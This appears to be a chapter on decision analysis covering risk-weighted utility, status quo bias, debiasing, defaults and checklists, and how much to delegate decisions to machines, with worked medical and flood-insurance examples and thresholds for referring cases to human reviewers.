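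Suppose every dollar matters equally to the homeowner and the chance of a flood is 1 in 100. Under expected utility she would decline the insurance. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², declining is worth $100,000 + 0.99² × $200,000, or $296,020, so she should pay up to $3,980 for insurance. But she still needs a probability, because at 1 in 500 she should decline. This theory therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity in the engineer's range.

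The best-known case for it is the Allais paradox, which Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, presents as a draw from 100 numbers. In a typical version, the prizes are:

| Option | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

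Most people prefer A to B and D to C. These preferences are inconsistent with expected utility theory, because the pairs differ only in the last column, which is the same within each pair. Buchak's theory allows them because A guarantees a fortune, and losing a guarantee may matter more than a slightly smaller chance of winning when the most likely result is nothing. If $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million, *r*(*p*) = *p*² produces these preferences.

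Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* connects the theory with Rabin's argument about small gambles. If every dollar matters equally to someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*², she will refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. But she will accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning more than $3,000, so her caution doesn't become absurd at larger stakes.

Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, agree that expected utility rules out reasonable preferences, but they also fault Buchak's theory. One awkward result concerns the same person, who finds a certain $25 and an even chance of $100 or nothing equally good. If a coin toss decides which she gets, Buchak's theory values the whole arrangement at only $18.75. She would therefore pay more than $6 to avoid the toss, although she doesn't mind which option she receives.

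The dispute affects how an analyst should interpret the homeowner's answers. She said that an even chance of $100,000 or $300,000 was as good as a certain $173,000. This could mean that she has logarithmic utility, or that every dollar matters equally to her and *r*(½) = 0.365. A gamble with a smaller spread can distinguish the two explanations. If she has logarithmic utility, she should value an even chance of $290,000 or $300,000 at about $294,960, barely below the average, whereas the other explanation implies $293,650.

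## Helping people act on the analysis

At odds of 1 in 100, the homeowner's analysis favours buying insurance, but she may still not buy it. People often know which option is better but don't take it. Two of the seven departures from the standard often cause this: a short time horizon and status quo bias, the preference for keeping things as they are.

### Short horizons

Protection usually costs money at once and pays off slowly. Suppose the homeowner's policy excludes damage from water that comes up the drain. If the two valves tend to jam together, that damage has a 0.25% chance each year, so her expected loss is $500 a year. A plumber offers to reroute the drain for $4,000, which would remove the risk. If her savings earn interest at a rate *r*, then *T* years of protection are worth:

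500 × [1 − (1 + *r*)^−*T*] / *r*

With interest at 4%, that comes to $481 for one year, $2,226 for five, $4,055 for ten and $7,811 for 25. If she expects to stay at least ten years, she should hire the plumber even if every dollar matters equally to her. But she will refuse if she looks only two years ahead.

Kunreuther, Önçüler and Slovic (1998), in *Time Insensitivity for Protective Investments*, tested whether people reason this way. In two studies, they varied how many years a protective measure would last and asked people whether they would buy it and the most they would pay. Fairly few participants behaved as the formula requires. Most either looked only a short way ahead or named the same maximum price however long the protection lasted.

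But they were generally willing to buy. Someone who would pay $4,500 for the new drain no matter how long it lasts makes a good choice if it lasts 25 years but wastes money if it lasts five. Ignoring how long protection lasts can therefore lead people to buy too much of it as well as too little.

Part of the trouble is that people struggle with the arithmetic. *Protective Measures, Personal Experience, and the Affective Psychology of Time* (2012) reports that few participants could correctly calculate the risk figures they needed to take time into account. An adviser can do these sums for them, as with the 22% chance of a flood over 25 years. *The Fragility of Time* found that people gave more weight to duration when they compared different periods side by side, received direct instruction, or saw a visual cue for the length of time. The analyst should therefore show the homeowner what the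 new drain is worth over one year next to what it is worth over 25. None of this helps if she doesn't have $4,000, and the 2002 review by Kunreuther and colleagues points out that tight budgets make short-sightedness worse.

### Keeping things as they are

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988), 486 students answered questions about imaginary decisions. In one, they had to choose among four investments for an inheritance from a great-uncle. Some had inherited cash, while others had inherited a portfolio with a large holding in one of the four and could switch at almost no cost.

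| Investment | Chosen when already held | Chosen when starting with cash | Chosen when another was held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk shares | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk shares | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

The groups were small, and the high-risk shares don't quite fit the pattern. Across all the questions of this kind, however, the results roughly followed two formulas, where *N* is the percentage who chose an option when nothing was yet in place:

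- percentage choosing it when it is the status quo = 17 + 0.83*N*
- percentage choosing it when something else is the status quo = 0.83*N*

If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, making one the status quo raises its share to about 59%. Unpopular options gain the most. If 10% of people would otherwise choose an option, about 25% choose it when it is the status quo.

In discussions afterwards, most students accepted that the group had shown the bias but doubted that they had shown it themselves. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, with about 300 Americans in each of two experiments. They found strong support for the bias in three of the questions, including the one about investments, but not in the one about car colour.

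These choices were hypothetical, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real ones. Harvard's staff could change their health plan every year, but in most years fewer than 4% did. Among staff aged 32 to 41, 33% of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 12% of those who enrolled in 1985 or 1986. The other age groups showed similar gaps.

Some of the long-standing members had a good reason to stay with Blue Cross, which let them keep their own doctors. When it introduced a cheaper plan that also allowed this, 466 of them switched to it in one year. They may have been weighing the options sensibly all along, or they may have found a small change easier to consider than a large one.

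The evidence from pensions is weaker. University staff could redirect their future contributions between shares and bonds for free, yet only 28% had ever done so, and only one in three called their original choice informed. But new members mostly chose a similar split to old ones, so not switching may have cost the old members little. Samuelson and Zeckhauser wondered what would happen if the annual statement compared several splits without marking the member's current one. An adviser could similarly describe "insured" and "uninsured" to the homeowner as two new arrangements and ask which she would pick if she had neither.

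### When every option is bad

People find it especially hard to choose when lives are at stake on both sides. Kunreuther and colleagues report that people facing such choices often say "I'd rather not think about it" or hand the decision to someone else. When his daughter was ill, the surgeon Atul Gawande let doctors he had never met decide, because he could not have lived with the guilt of choosing wrongly.

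*Tragic Choices*, which draws on interviews and three laboratory studies, found that people felt worse about a tragic medical decision when they saw themselves as its cause than when someone else had made the same choice. But they also resented losing the option to choose. A doctor who decides for the family may therefore spare them some distress but leave them resentful. Recommending a treatment and leaving the family free to refuse it seems a reasonable compromise.

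Doing nothing can also feel more innocent than acting. In *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990), people hesitated to give an imaginary child a vaccine that could kill, even when the disease was much more likely to kill. Their reluctance spared them guilt but left the child more likely to die.

A lottery can help when people are unwilling to favour one person over another. In *Not Taking Responsibility*, Gordon-Hecker, Rosensaft-Eshel and colleagues (2017) asked students to award a café voucher to one of two contestants with equal quiz scores. Twelve of the 23 students who had to pick the winner themselves destroyed the voucher, compared with none of the 21 who could leave the choice to chance. In another experiment, people readily chose which of two shared computers to upgrade, so the difficulty lay in treating people unequally, not in choosing between identical options. The voucher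 was worth only about $3, so the finding may not apply to decisions such as who gets a scarce hospital bed, and a lottery works only where the candidates have equal claims.

Professionals can stall too. In *Decision inertia*, Alison, Power and colleagues observed 194 people from 14 agencies, including the police, fire and ambulance services, during a two-day simulated disaster. The agencies talked to one another less when a decision had no deadline, involved several agencies or lacked a shared goal. Instead, they sought unnecessary information from within their own organisations and put off acting.

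Power and Alison describe this as going back and forth between assessing the situation and comparing options until it is too late to act, despite knowing that delay is dangerous. Unlike the town waiting for a study of its marsh, people stuck in this way have no useful information coming. The Psychologist, a magazine, suggests artificial deadlines. The simulation can't show that they work, since the decisions with and without deadlines differed in other ways, but setting one takes little effort. The homeowner could pick a date before the flood season and write down what she would need to learn by then to change her mind.

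### Training

In 2002 Kunreuther and colleagues wrote that knowledge about training was largely anecdotal. They could point to one set of careful experiments, reported in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986). These taught people the law of large numbers, which implies that a large random sample usually resembles the whole more closely than a small one. Some participants read four pages about estimating the share of blue gumballs in an urn, and others worked through three everyday examples.

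Everyone then answered open questions. In one, a man plays two slot machines for a few minutes a day and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about the odds. A good answer points out that the newcomer has a much smaller sample. Training made such answers more common and better. People who had seen only examples about measurable things, such as sporting results, improved just as much on questions about personal impressions. The same lesson would help a homeowner who thinks thirty years without a flood prove that the river is safe.

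Trained participants had read in their instructions that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems, but people making real decisions get no such hint. Fong and colleagues partly addressed this worry with another experiment, in which formal statistics teaching still helped people tested entirely outside the course setting. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, also found large effects from graduate training in psychology and medicine. But the physicians in the lung-cancer study still changed their choice when the wording changed, despite their medical training. Skill can also be limited to one subject. Weather forecasters who are well calibrated about rain are overconfident about general knowledge.

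Later researchers tried to train people to avoid particular biases. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) gave participants either a half-hour video or an hour-long computer game. Both explained three biases and ways to counter them, such as looking for evidence against one's first idea. The game also led players to make the errors, then showed them how badly they had done and let them practise.

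| Training | Smallest reduction in bias at once | Smallest reduction at least two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 32% | 24% |
| Video | 19% | 19% |

Two months is a long time for the effect of one session to last, and the improvement extended to types of problem that the training had not covered. But the improvement was measured by scores on test questions, and the six biases, chosen by the American intelligence agency that funded the work, did not include short horizons or status quo bias. The results therefore don't show that training would get the homeowner to call the plumber.

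Sellier and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field*, tested the training on something closer to a real decision. They gave one of the games to 290 graduate students either before or after the students solved a business case in one of their courses, without telling them that the two were connected. In the case, which is modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, a racing team with a history of engine failures must decide whether to compete. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* explains, the data show that the engine is almost certain to fail, but the story tempts readers to race.

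Students who had already had the training were 29% less likely to choose to race. The right answer was also the cautious one, so training that merely made students timid would have produced the same result. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* therefore goes too far in taking this as evidence that training doesn't make people overcorrect. The students' written answers are better evidence, because trained students did less one-sided testing of their first idea. A second case in which the bold choice is correct would show whether training just makes people timid. Course schedules, rather than random assignment, determined who trained first, and no one's life or money depended on the answer.

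### Checklists and imagining failure

A checklist is meant to make people do what they already know they should. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and giving antibiotics on time.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared surgical results at eight hospitals around the world before and after they adopted the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11% to 7%. But the study had no control group, and staff knew that researchers were watching them.

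Ontario then told its hospitals to use checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations before the change with a similar number after it. The 30-day death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications hardly changed. The study covered only three months before and three months after the change, and its results are consistent with anything from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death to a very slight rise.

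A Norwegian trial supports the checklist more strongly. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015), surgical departments at two hospitals adopted the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, though the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. The results most likely differ because a checklist works when a team stops and talks, but does little when someone ticks the boxes because a ministry requires it.

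Checklists cover known dangers. Gary Klein recommends looking for others with a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed disastrously and each member privately writes down the reasons before anyone speaks. Writing first keeps the ideas independent, and the exercise makes it acceptable for doubters to criticise a plan their boss likes.

Trials have tested only part of this. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) found that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a flu epidemic plan more than listing the plan's strengths and weaknesses did. That is useful if they were overconfident, but the study did not show that premortems find the dangers that matter or that the revised plans succeed more often. A premortem takes perhaps half an hour, so weak evidence may be enough to justify one before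 a large and irreversible step, though it is a poor choice for someone who is already too frightened to act.

### Defaults

A default is the option people get if they make no choice. The designer selects that option, and status quo bias makes people more likely to keep it.

The best-known evidence on defaults in insurance comes from *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (1993), by Eric Johnson and colleagues. New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers pay less for car insurance if they accepted a limited right to sue after an accident. In Pennsylvania the full right was the default, and 75% of drivers kept it. In New Jersey the limited right was the default, and only 20% paid extra for the full right, as Xiao and colleagues report. Drivers in the two states may have differed in other ways, but Johnson's group found a similar but smaller gap when they posed the choice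 as a hypothetical question and varied only the default.

A difference of 55 points shows how powerful a default can be, but not which state's drivers were better off. A default improves decisions only if its designer knows what most people would want after thinking about it, and an insurer that profits from one of the options is not a neutral judge of that.

Defaults also vary considerably in strength. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, combined 58 studies and found a fairly large average effect, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates such averages. Mertens and colleagues (2022) estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations for "nudges" of all kinds (changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open). Maier and colleagues (2022),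 in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, corrected the same data for this bias and got 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, their corrected estimate was too uncertain to show whether there was an average effect.

That average mixes very different interventions, so it isn't a good reason to dismiss the stronger cases. In one trial that Morewedge and colleagues describe, university employees given an appointment they could cancel were 36% more likely to get a flu vaccination than those given a link for booking one. A default suits this choice because most people who get the appointment benefit and the others can easily cancel. A mortgage lender could likewise include flood cover unless the borrower declines it. A default would be wrong for choosing between surgery and radiation for Ms Jones, because the right choice depends on values that differ from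 one patient to the next.

### Spreading the cost of protection

When a large upfront cost keeps people from acting, spreading out the payments may help more than trying to change how they think. Kunreuther and colleagues give the example of a homeowner who hesitates to spend $10,000 on storm shutters. They propose that her insurer lower her premium and that a bank lend her the money, perhaps as part of her mortgage.

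Suppose the shutters would reduce her insurer's expected claims by $900 a year, and the insurer passes all of that on as a discount. A 20-year loan at 5% costs her about $802 a year, so she is $98 better off in the first year and no longer has to imagine a storm decades away to see the benefit. If the discount were only $600, the loan would leave her $202 a year worse off, which suggests that the shutters may not be worth buying for the insured damage alone.

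Much of the evidence for discounts comes from what people say they would do, and they may well do less when they have to pay. *Willingness of Homeowners to Mitigate Climate Risk through Insurance* (Botzen, Aerts and van den Bergh, 2009) reports a survey of Dutch homeowners. About two-thirds said they would invest in water barriers in return for a lower premium, but only about a fifth said they would replace their floors with water-resistant ones.

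American programmes for solar panels offer a partial test of loans tied to a house. The owner repays the loan through the property tax, and a later owner takes over both the panels and the payments, so even someone who expects to move soon can afford to invest. *Promoting Clean Energy Investment* (Kirkpatrick and Bennear, 2014) found that such loans increased installations in California. But solar panels cut electricity bills immediately, while raising a house may bring no visible benefit for fifty years.

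Multi-year insurance addresses a different failure, letting a policy lapse. *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) found that people typically kept flood insurance for two to four years, less time than they usually stay in a house. With a five-year policy, they would stay insured by default. The insurer would want to charge more for fixing its premium so far ahead, and the homeowner would be less free to respond to next year's survey unless she could cancel.

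Incentives can also backfire. Morewedge and colleagues cite Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, because the fine let them pay to do so. Where financial incentives fail, a government can require protection, and Kunreuther and colleagues count building codes among the successes. But they doubt that governments, which face elections every few years, are any less short-sighted than the people they govern.

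### Whether formal decision analysis improves results

Bell and colleagues looked for controlled evidence in 1988 and found none. Researchers have since run trials of the method itself in medicine, where enough patients make consequential choices to allow comparison.

*Two Computer Based Decision Aids for Mode of Delivery* (Montgomery et al., 2007) randomly assigned 742 pregnant women who had previously had a caesarean to three groups. The first received usual care. The second also used a program that described the possible outcomes of a planned caesarean and a vaginal birth. The third rated how good or bad each outcome would be for them, and a program combined their ratings with probabilities in a decision tree to recommend the option with the higher expected utility.

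Both programs left women less torn about their decision than usual care did. In the decision-analysis group, 37% gave birth vaginally, compared with 30% under usual care and 29% among those given information alone, but the difference from usual care could be due to chance. A higher rate would not in itself have been a success, since neither kind of birth is right for everyone. The information program reduced women's uncertainty at least as much as the decision analysis did, which suggests that clear facts account for much of the benefit.

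In a trial for patients with an irregular heartbeat, one version of the decision aid asked patients to compare gambles, much as the analyst did to find the homeowner's certainty equivalent. The researchers dropped that version early because patients found the exercise confusing (Murtagh and colleagues, 2007). A method that needs such answers can therefore fail at the stage of collecting them.

Simpler aids have a much better record. *Decision Aids for People Facing Health Treatment or Screening Decisions* (Stacey et al., 2024) reviewed 209 trials with more than 100,000 participants. The aids, many of them leaflets, videos or websites, raised patients' knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100 and made them more likely to choose an option that matched their informed values. The aids improved the quality of high-stakes choices, but there is still little evidence that formal analysis leaves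 people healthier or richer. Trials of bias training and premortems have mostly used imaginary cases, so we don't yet know how well those aids work when a life or a house is at risk.

Trials of protection against rare disasters face an extra difficulty, which is that the disaster often won't happen during the trial. Suppose researchers gave 1,000 homeowners beside the Brown River an analyst and left another 1,000 without one. If the chance of a flood is 1 in 100 each year, there is a 95% chance of no flood in five years. If the river did flood, it would hit both groups at once, so the trial would record only one event.

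Spreading the homeowners over many rivers would give about 50 flooded houses in each group. If the analyst had persuaded one homeowner in ten to buy cover she would otherwise have gone without, about five fewer of those 50 would be uninsured, and chance could easily hide that difference. Researchers could count policies bought instead of uninsured losses, but some people are right to decline cover. A better measure, already used in the trials of patient aids, is whether each person understood the odds and chose the option that fits what she says she values.

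## Working out which decisions to hand to a machine

Most decision aids leave the choice to a person, but a machine can also make it, so someone has to work out which choices to hand over. The designers of an early medical program faced this question when a mistake could kill a patient.

### A program that stored an expert's values

Pathfinder, the subject of *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991), helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope. A patient with Hodgkin's disease had about a 90% chance of a cure if doctors treated it at once. If the pathologist mistook it for a harmless infection, the chance fell below 20% by the time major symptoms appeared. General pathologists disagreed with specialists in as many as half of these cases.

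Most medical programs of the time imitated experts' rules of thumb, including their mistakes. David Heckerman, whom Ronald Howard had taught decision analysis, built a program that stored probabilities and utilities instead. One specialist supplied about 14,000 probabilities, covering more than 60 diseases and about 100 features of the tissue. A pathologist entered what she saw, and the program updated the probability of each disease. It then suggested what to examine next by comparing the value of each possible observation with its cost, as the homeowner's analyst did for the survey.

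The specialist also judged how bad it would be for a patient with each disease to receive each possible diagnosis. He used Howard's micromort as the unit and valued one at $20. At that price, a needless course of antibiotics that he would pay $100 to avoid counts as 5 micromorts. Building this part of the program took about 60 hours.

Pathfinder could therefore have chosen a diagnosis even when several diseases remained possible, but Heckerman did not allow it to, because patients differ in what they want and the best diagnosis changed somewhat with their utilities. He could safely let the program suggest what to examine next without knowing the patient's values, because those suggestions stayed the same when the utilities changed.

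In a test on 53 cases, the specialist rated Pathfinder's probabilities an average of 8.9 out of 10, compared with 8.0 for an earlier version that ignored most links between features. He did not know which version had produced which figures. But he had supplied the probabilities himself, so the test mainly showed that the program agreed with him.

Many newer systems learn from records of past cases. Hüllermeier (2021), in *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated Decision Making*, explains why this is harder for decisions than for predictions. A disease exists whether or not anyone diagnoses it, so later tests can show whether a diagnosis was right. But no record shows which treatment was best, because nobody sees how a patient would have done on a treatment she didn't receive. The records also reflect the habits and prejudices of the people who made the decisions.

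Pathfinder's designers could look up how much harm it assigned to missing a case of Hodgkin's disease. A system trained on thousands of doctors' choices may contain no such figure, so people would have to infer the values it applies from its recommendations.

### How much to hand over

Engineers have long used a ten-step scale to describe automation. At the lowest step, the computer gives no help. At successively higher steps, it suggests an option, acts if a person approves, and acts unless a person objects in time. At the highest step, it acts without telling anyone.

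*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies such levels separately to four kinds of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, the homeowner's software could read the river gauge and estimate the chance of a flood on its own, recommend a policy, and buy it only if she agrees. Pathfinder did much of the analysis but left the choice to people.

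A small step on the scale can make a large difference because it can change what happens when she does nothing. She stays uninsured if the software needs her approval, but ends up insured if it buys the policy unless she objects. In the second case, status quo bias favours whatever the software picked, so her power to object may protect her less than it seems to.

The right level depends first on the size of the possible loss and how easily someone can reverse it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, include both in a longer list of features to consider before delegating a task. They would put tighter controls on deleting a database or making a financial trade than on drafting an email. A simple way to apply the two tests is:

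| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Small loss** | The machine decides, and a person checks a sample | The machine decides within fixed limits |
| **Large loss** | The machine decides, and a person checks while there is still time to undo it | A person decides, or the machine passes doubtful cases to one before acting |

Two other features on the list can change the answer. One is how easily someone can check the result. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, so it matters little whether anyone trusts the system that wrote it. The other is how far success depends on taste or values, as it does in Ms Jones's choice between cancer treatments. Tomašev and colleagues add that closely monitoring a critical task can cost more than having a person do the work. However, they have not shown that organisations using their framework delegate better.

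Few of the actions that people now delegate seem hard to reverse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines nearly a million actions by software agents built on the company's Claude models. Of these, 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and about 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions. Claude itself classified the actions and judged each one alone, so it might not flag a series of small payments that together empty an account.

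### When a probability is high enough to act

The bottom right-hand cell of the table does not specify which cases count as doubtful. Anyone willing to assign a number to the harm from each kind of mistake can calculate this.

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient, with no further tests available. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. C_miss is the extra harm from not treating a patient who has it, compared with treating her. C_false is the extra harm from treating a patient who doesn't have it, compared with not treating her.

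- expected cost of treating = (1 − *p*) × C_false
- expected cost of not treating = *p* × C_miss

The two are equal at the treatment threshold:

*p* = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Treating a patient has a lower expected harm than not treating when the probability of disease is above a threshold. If missing a disease is 100 times as harmful as treating someone needlessly, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. This calculation follows equations that *The threshold model revisited* takes from the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer.

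The homeowner's break-even chance of 1 in 80 fits the same formula. Insuring needlessly costs her $2,500, and being uninsured in a flood costs her $197,500 more than insuring would have.

Doctors often want far more certainty than the formula requires. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of when to treat suspected tuberculosis. Calculated thresholds were mostly around a 2% to 3% probability of disease, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. In a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda, the calculated threshold was 2.7% and the workers' own was 52.5%. Adding treatment costs and the regret of treating wrongly raised the calculated threshold to only 11.9%.

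Telling doctors the threshold may not be enough to change this. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) asked 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, whether they would treat imaginary patients, and told them the probability above which treatment was justified. Fewer chose to treat when the benefits were smaller relative to the harms, as the formula predicts. But a model that combined the calculation with anticipated regret matched their choices better than expected utility did.

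A designer has to take a side in this disagreement. A system that learns to imitate physicians will probably withhold treatment until the probability of disease is high, while one that follows the calculation will treat many more people who turn out to be healthy. The physicians may be giving too much weight to harm from their own actions, as people did when they hesitated to vaccinate an imaginary child. But they may also know about overloaded clinics and side effects that the calculation leaves out. The designer should therefore ask them what is missing before overruling them.

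### When to pass a case to a person

Now suppose the machine can also refer the case to a doctor, at a cost of 0.2. She recognises 90% of patients who have the disease (her sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (her specificity). Her errors are independent of the machine's, meaning that among patients with the same true condition, she is no more likely to be wrong about those the machine gets wrong.

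If the machine passes her a case and follows her verdict, she will miss a tenth of the patients who have the disease and treat a tenth of those who don't. The expected cost is:

0.2 + *p* × 0.1 × 100 + (1 − *p*) × 0.1 × 1 = 0.3 + 9.9*p*

The machine should leave the patient untreated if that has a lower expected loss than a review. The two losses are equal when 100*p* = 0.3 + 9.9*p*, so *p* is 0.3/90.1, or about 0.33%. It should treat without a review if treatment has the lower expected loss. Treatment and review have equal losses when 1 − *p* = 0.3 + 9.9*p*, so *p* is 0.7/10.9, or about 6.4%. The machine should send cases it rates between 0.33% and 6.4% for review, and decide the rest.

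| Machine's estimate | Cost of no treatment | Cost of treatment | Cost of review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.31 | Leave untreated |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | Review |
| 2% | 2.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | Review |
| 5% | 5.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 | Review |
| 10% | 10.00 | 0.90 | 1.29 | Treat |

For other costs and other reviewers, with Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the limits are:

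- lower limit = [C_review + (1 − Sp) × C_false] / [Se × C_miss + (1 − Sp) × C_false]
- upper limit = [Sp × C_false − C_review] / [Sp × C_false + (1 − Se) × C_miss]

If the review is free, these become the formulas that de Rooij and colleagues give for deciding when to order a medical test. The reviewer is in effect a test, and like the homeowner's survey, she is worth consulting only if her answer could change the decision. At 10%, it shouldn't, because even if she clears the patient, the chance of disease is still about 1.2%, above the treatment threshold.

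Having her review everyone may not be safer. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients, and the machine correctly rates 9,000 of them at 0.1%, 800 at 2% and 200 at 30%.

| Policy | Total expected cost |
|---|---|
| Machine decides every case | 1,824 |
| Machine passes on the 800 patients rated at 2% | 1,438 |
| Doctor decides every case | 3,842 |

Reviewing everyone costs more than twice as much as reviewing no one. Most of the extra cost comes from the 9,000 patients at very low risk. Reviewing them costs 1,800, and the doctor needlessly treats about 900 of them. In the highest-risk group, she also sends home about 6 of the 60 people with the disease, all of whom the machine would have treated.

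Higher stakes don't always call for more review. If the harm from a missed disease is 1,000 instead of 100, the limits fall to about 0.03% and 0.69%. The machine should then treat a patient with a 2% chance of disease without human review, because treatment does little harm and a miss does a great deal. But if the harm from a miss is 100 and the harm from treating needlessly is 20, as it might be for an operation, the limits are about 2.4% and 64%. A person's judgment is most useful when both mistakes are serious, because neither choice is then a safe default.

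The rule depends heavily on how independent the reviewer's judgment is from the machine's. If she repeats what the machine would have done, a review adds 0.2 to the cost of every case and prevents no errors. A partial overlap between her errors and the machine's can be nearly as bad. Patients who are hard for the machine to classify may be hard for anyone to judge, and if she is right about only 60% of them, whether or not they have the disease, a review is never worth 0.2. Her overall accuracy could still be 90%, because most of the patients she sees in ordinary practice are easier to judge.

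The machine's probabilities also have to be accurate. If it gives 0.2% to a group of patients whose true chance is 0.6%, it will send them home when a doctor should have seen them. Hüllermeier distinguishes uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance, and a single probability can hide the difference. A machine might give two patients the same 0.2% even though its training data included thousands of patients like the first and none like the second. A cautious designer would have the machine refer the second patient to a doctor whatever her probability.

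### Machines that learn when to defer

Researchers have built systems that learn from data when to defer to an expert, an approach called learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier to predict the answer and a "rejector" to decide whether to use that prediction or ask the expert. Training penalizes the classifier's mistakes on the cases the system keeps and the expert's mistakes on the cases it passes on. It can also add a charge for the expert's time on each case passed on.

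That total is hard to minimise directly, because it jumps whenever a case moves between the person and the machine. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smoother function. They prove that the replacement is consistent, which roughly means that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the best division of work.

Such a system can do better than fixed limits because it can learn which cases a reviewer is good at and which she is poor at. For example, the machine might rate two patients at 2% each, so that treating either has an expected cost of 0.98. If the doctor is 90% accurate with patients like the first and 60% accurate with patients like the second, the expected cost of passing the case to her is 0.50 for the first and 1.39 for the second. The machine should therefore pass the first patient to the doctor and treat the second, although it gave them the same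 rating. It can also specialise in the cases that the doctor finds difficult by training more on them.

To learn this, the system needs a sample of cases with both the correct answer and the reviewer's own decision. For a rare disease, the sample has to be large. If 1 patient in 100 has the disease, a doctor must review about 5,000 people to see 50 who have it. If she recognises 45 of the 50, her true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. She should also make these decisions under conditions like those she will work in, because she may do worse with a steady stream of difficult patients than with a mixed set she can judge at leisure.

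The designer must also know how many cases the doctor can review. If she would get too many, he can raise the charge for a review until she can handle them all. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 narrows the limits to about 0.67% and 3.7%, so she still sees the patients for whom her opinion is most valuable.

Reviewers also change, as when a hospital has different doctors on different shifts, and a rule trained on one doctor may work badly for another. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses this problem, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) also considers what advice to give the chosen expert.

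*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes, as one of its methods, a system that makes no recommendation where it estimates that experts would agree, and specialises in the remaining cases. This is sensible if experts agree because they know something that the recorded outcomes miss, but a mistake if they agree because they all learned the same bad habit, as doctors might with a 50% threshold for tuberculosis.

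### How people choose to delegate

People don't usually work out limits like these before they delegate. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. People seemed to forgive another person's errors more easily than a machine's.

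*Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, found that participants changed their estimates more when they believed advice came from an algorithm than when they believed the same advice came from people. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result above, because these participants had generally not seen the algorithm fail. Their preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary participants did. A later experiment by Dietvorst's group found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

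People who use AI agents for work seem to delegate more as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, a programming tool, let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not stopped watching it. Some of the change may be due to people who dislike the tool, who probably give up long before their 750th session. Programmers can also undo many mistakes, so their habits may be a poor guide to delegating medical or financial decisions.

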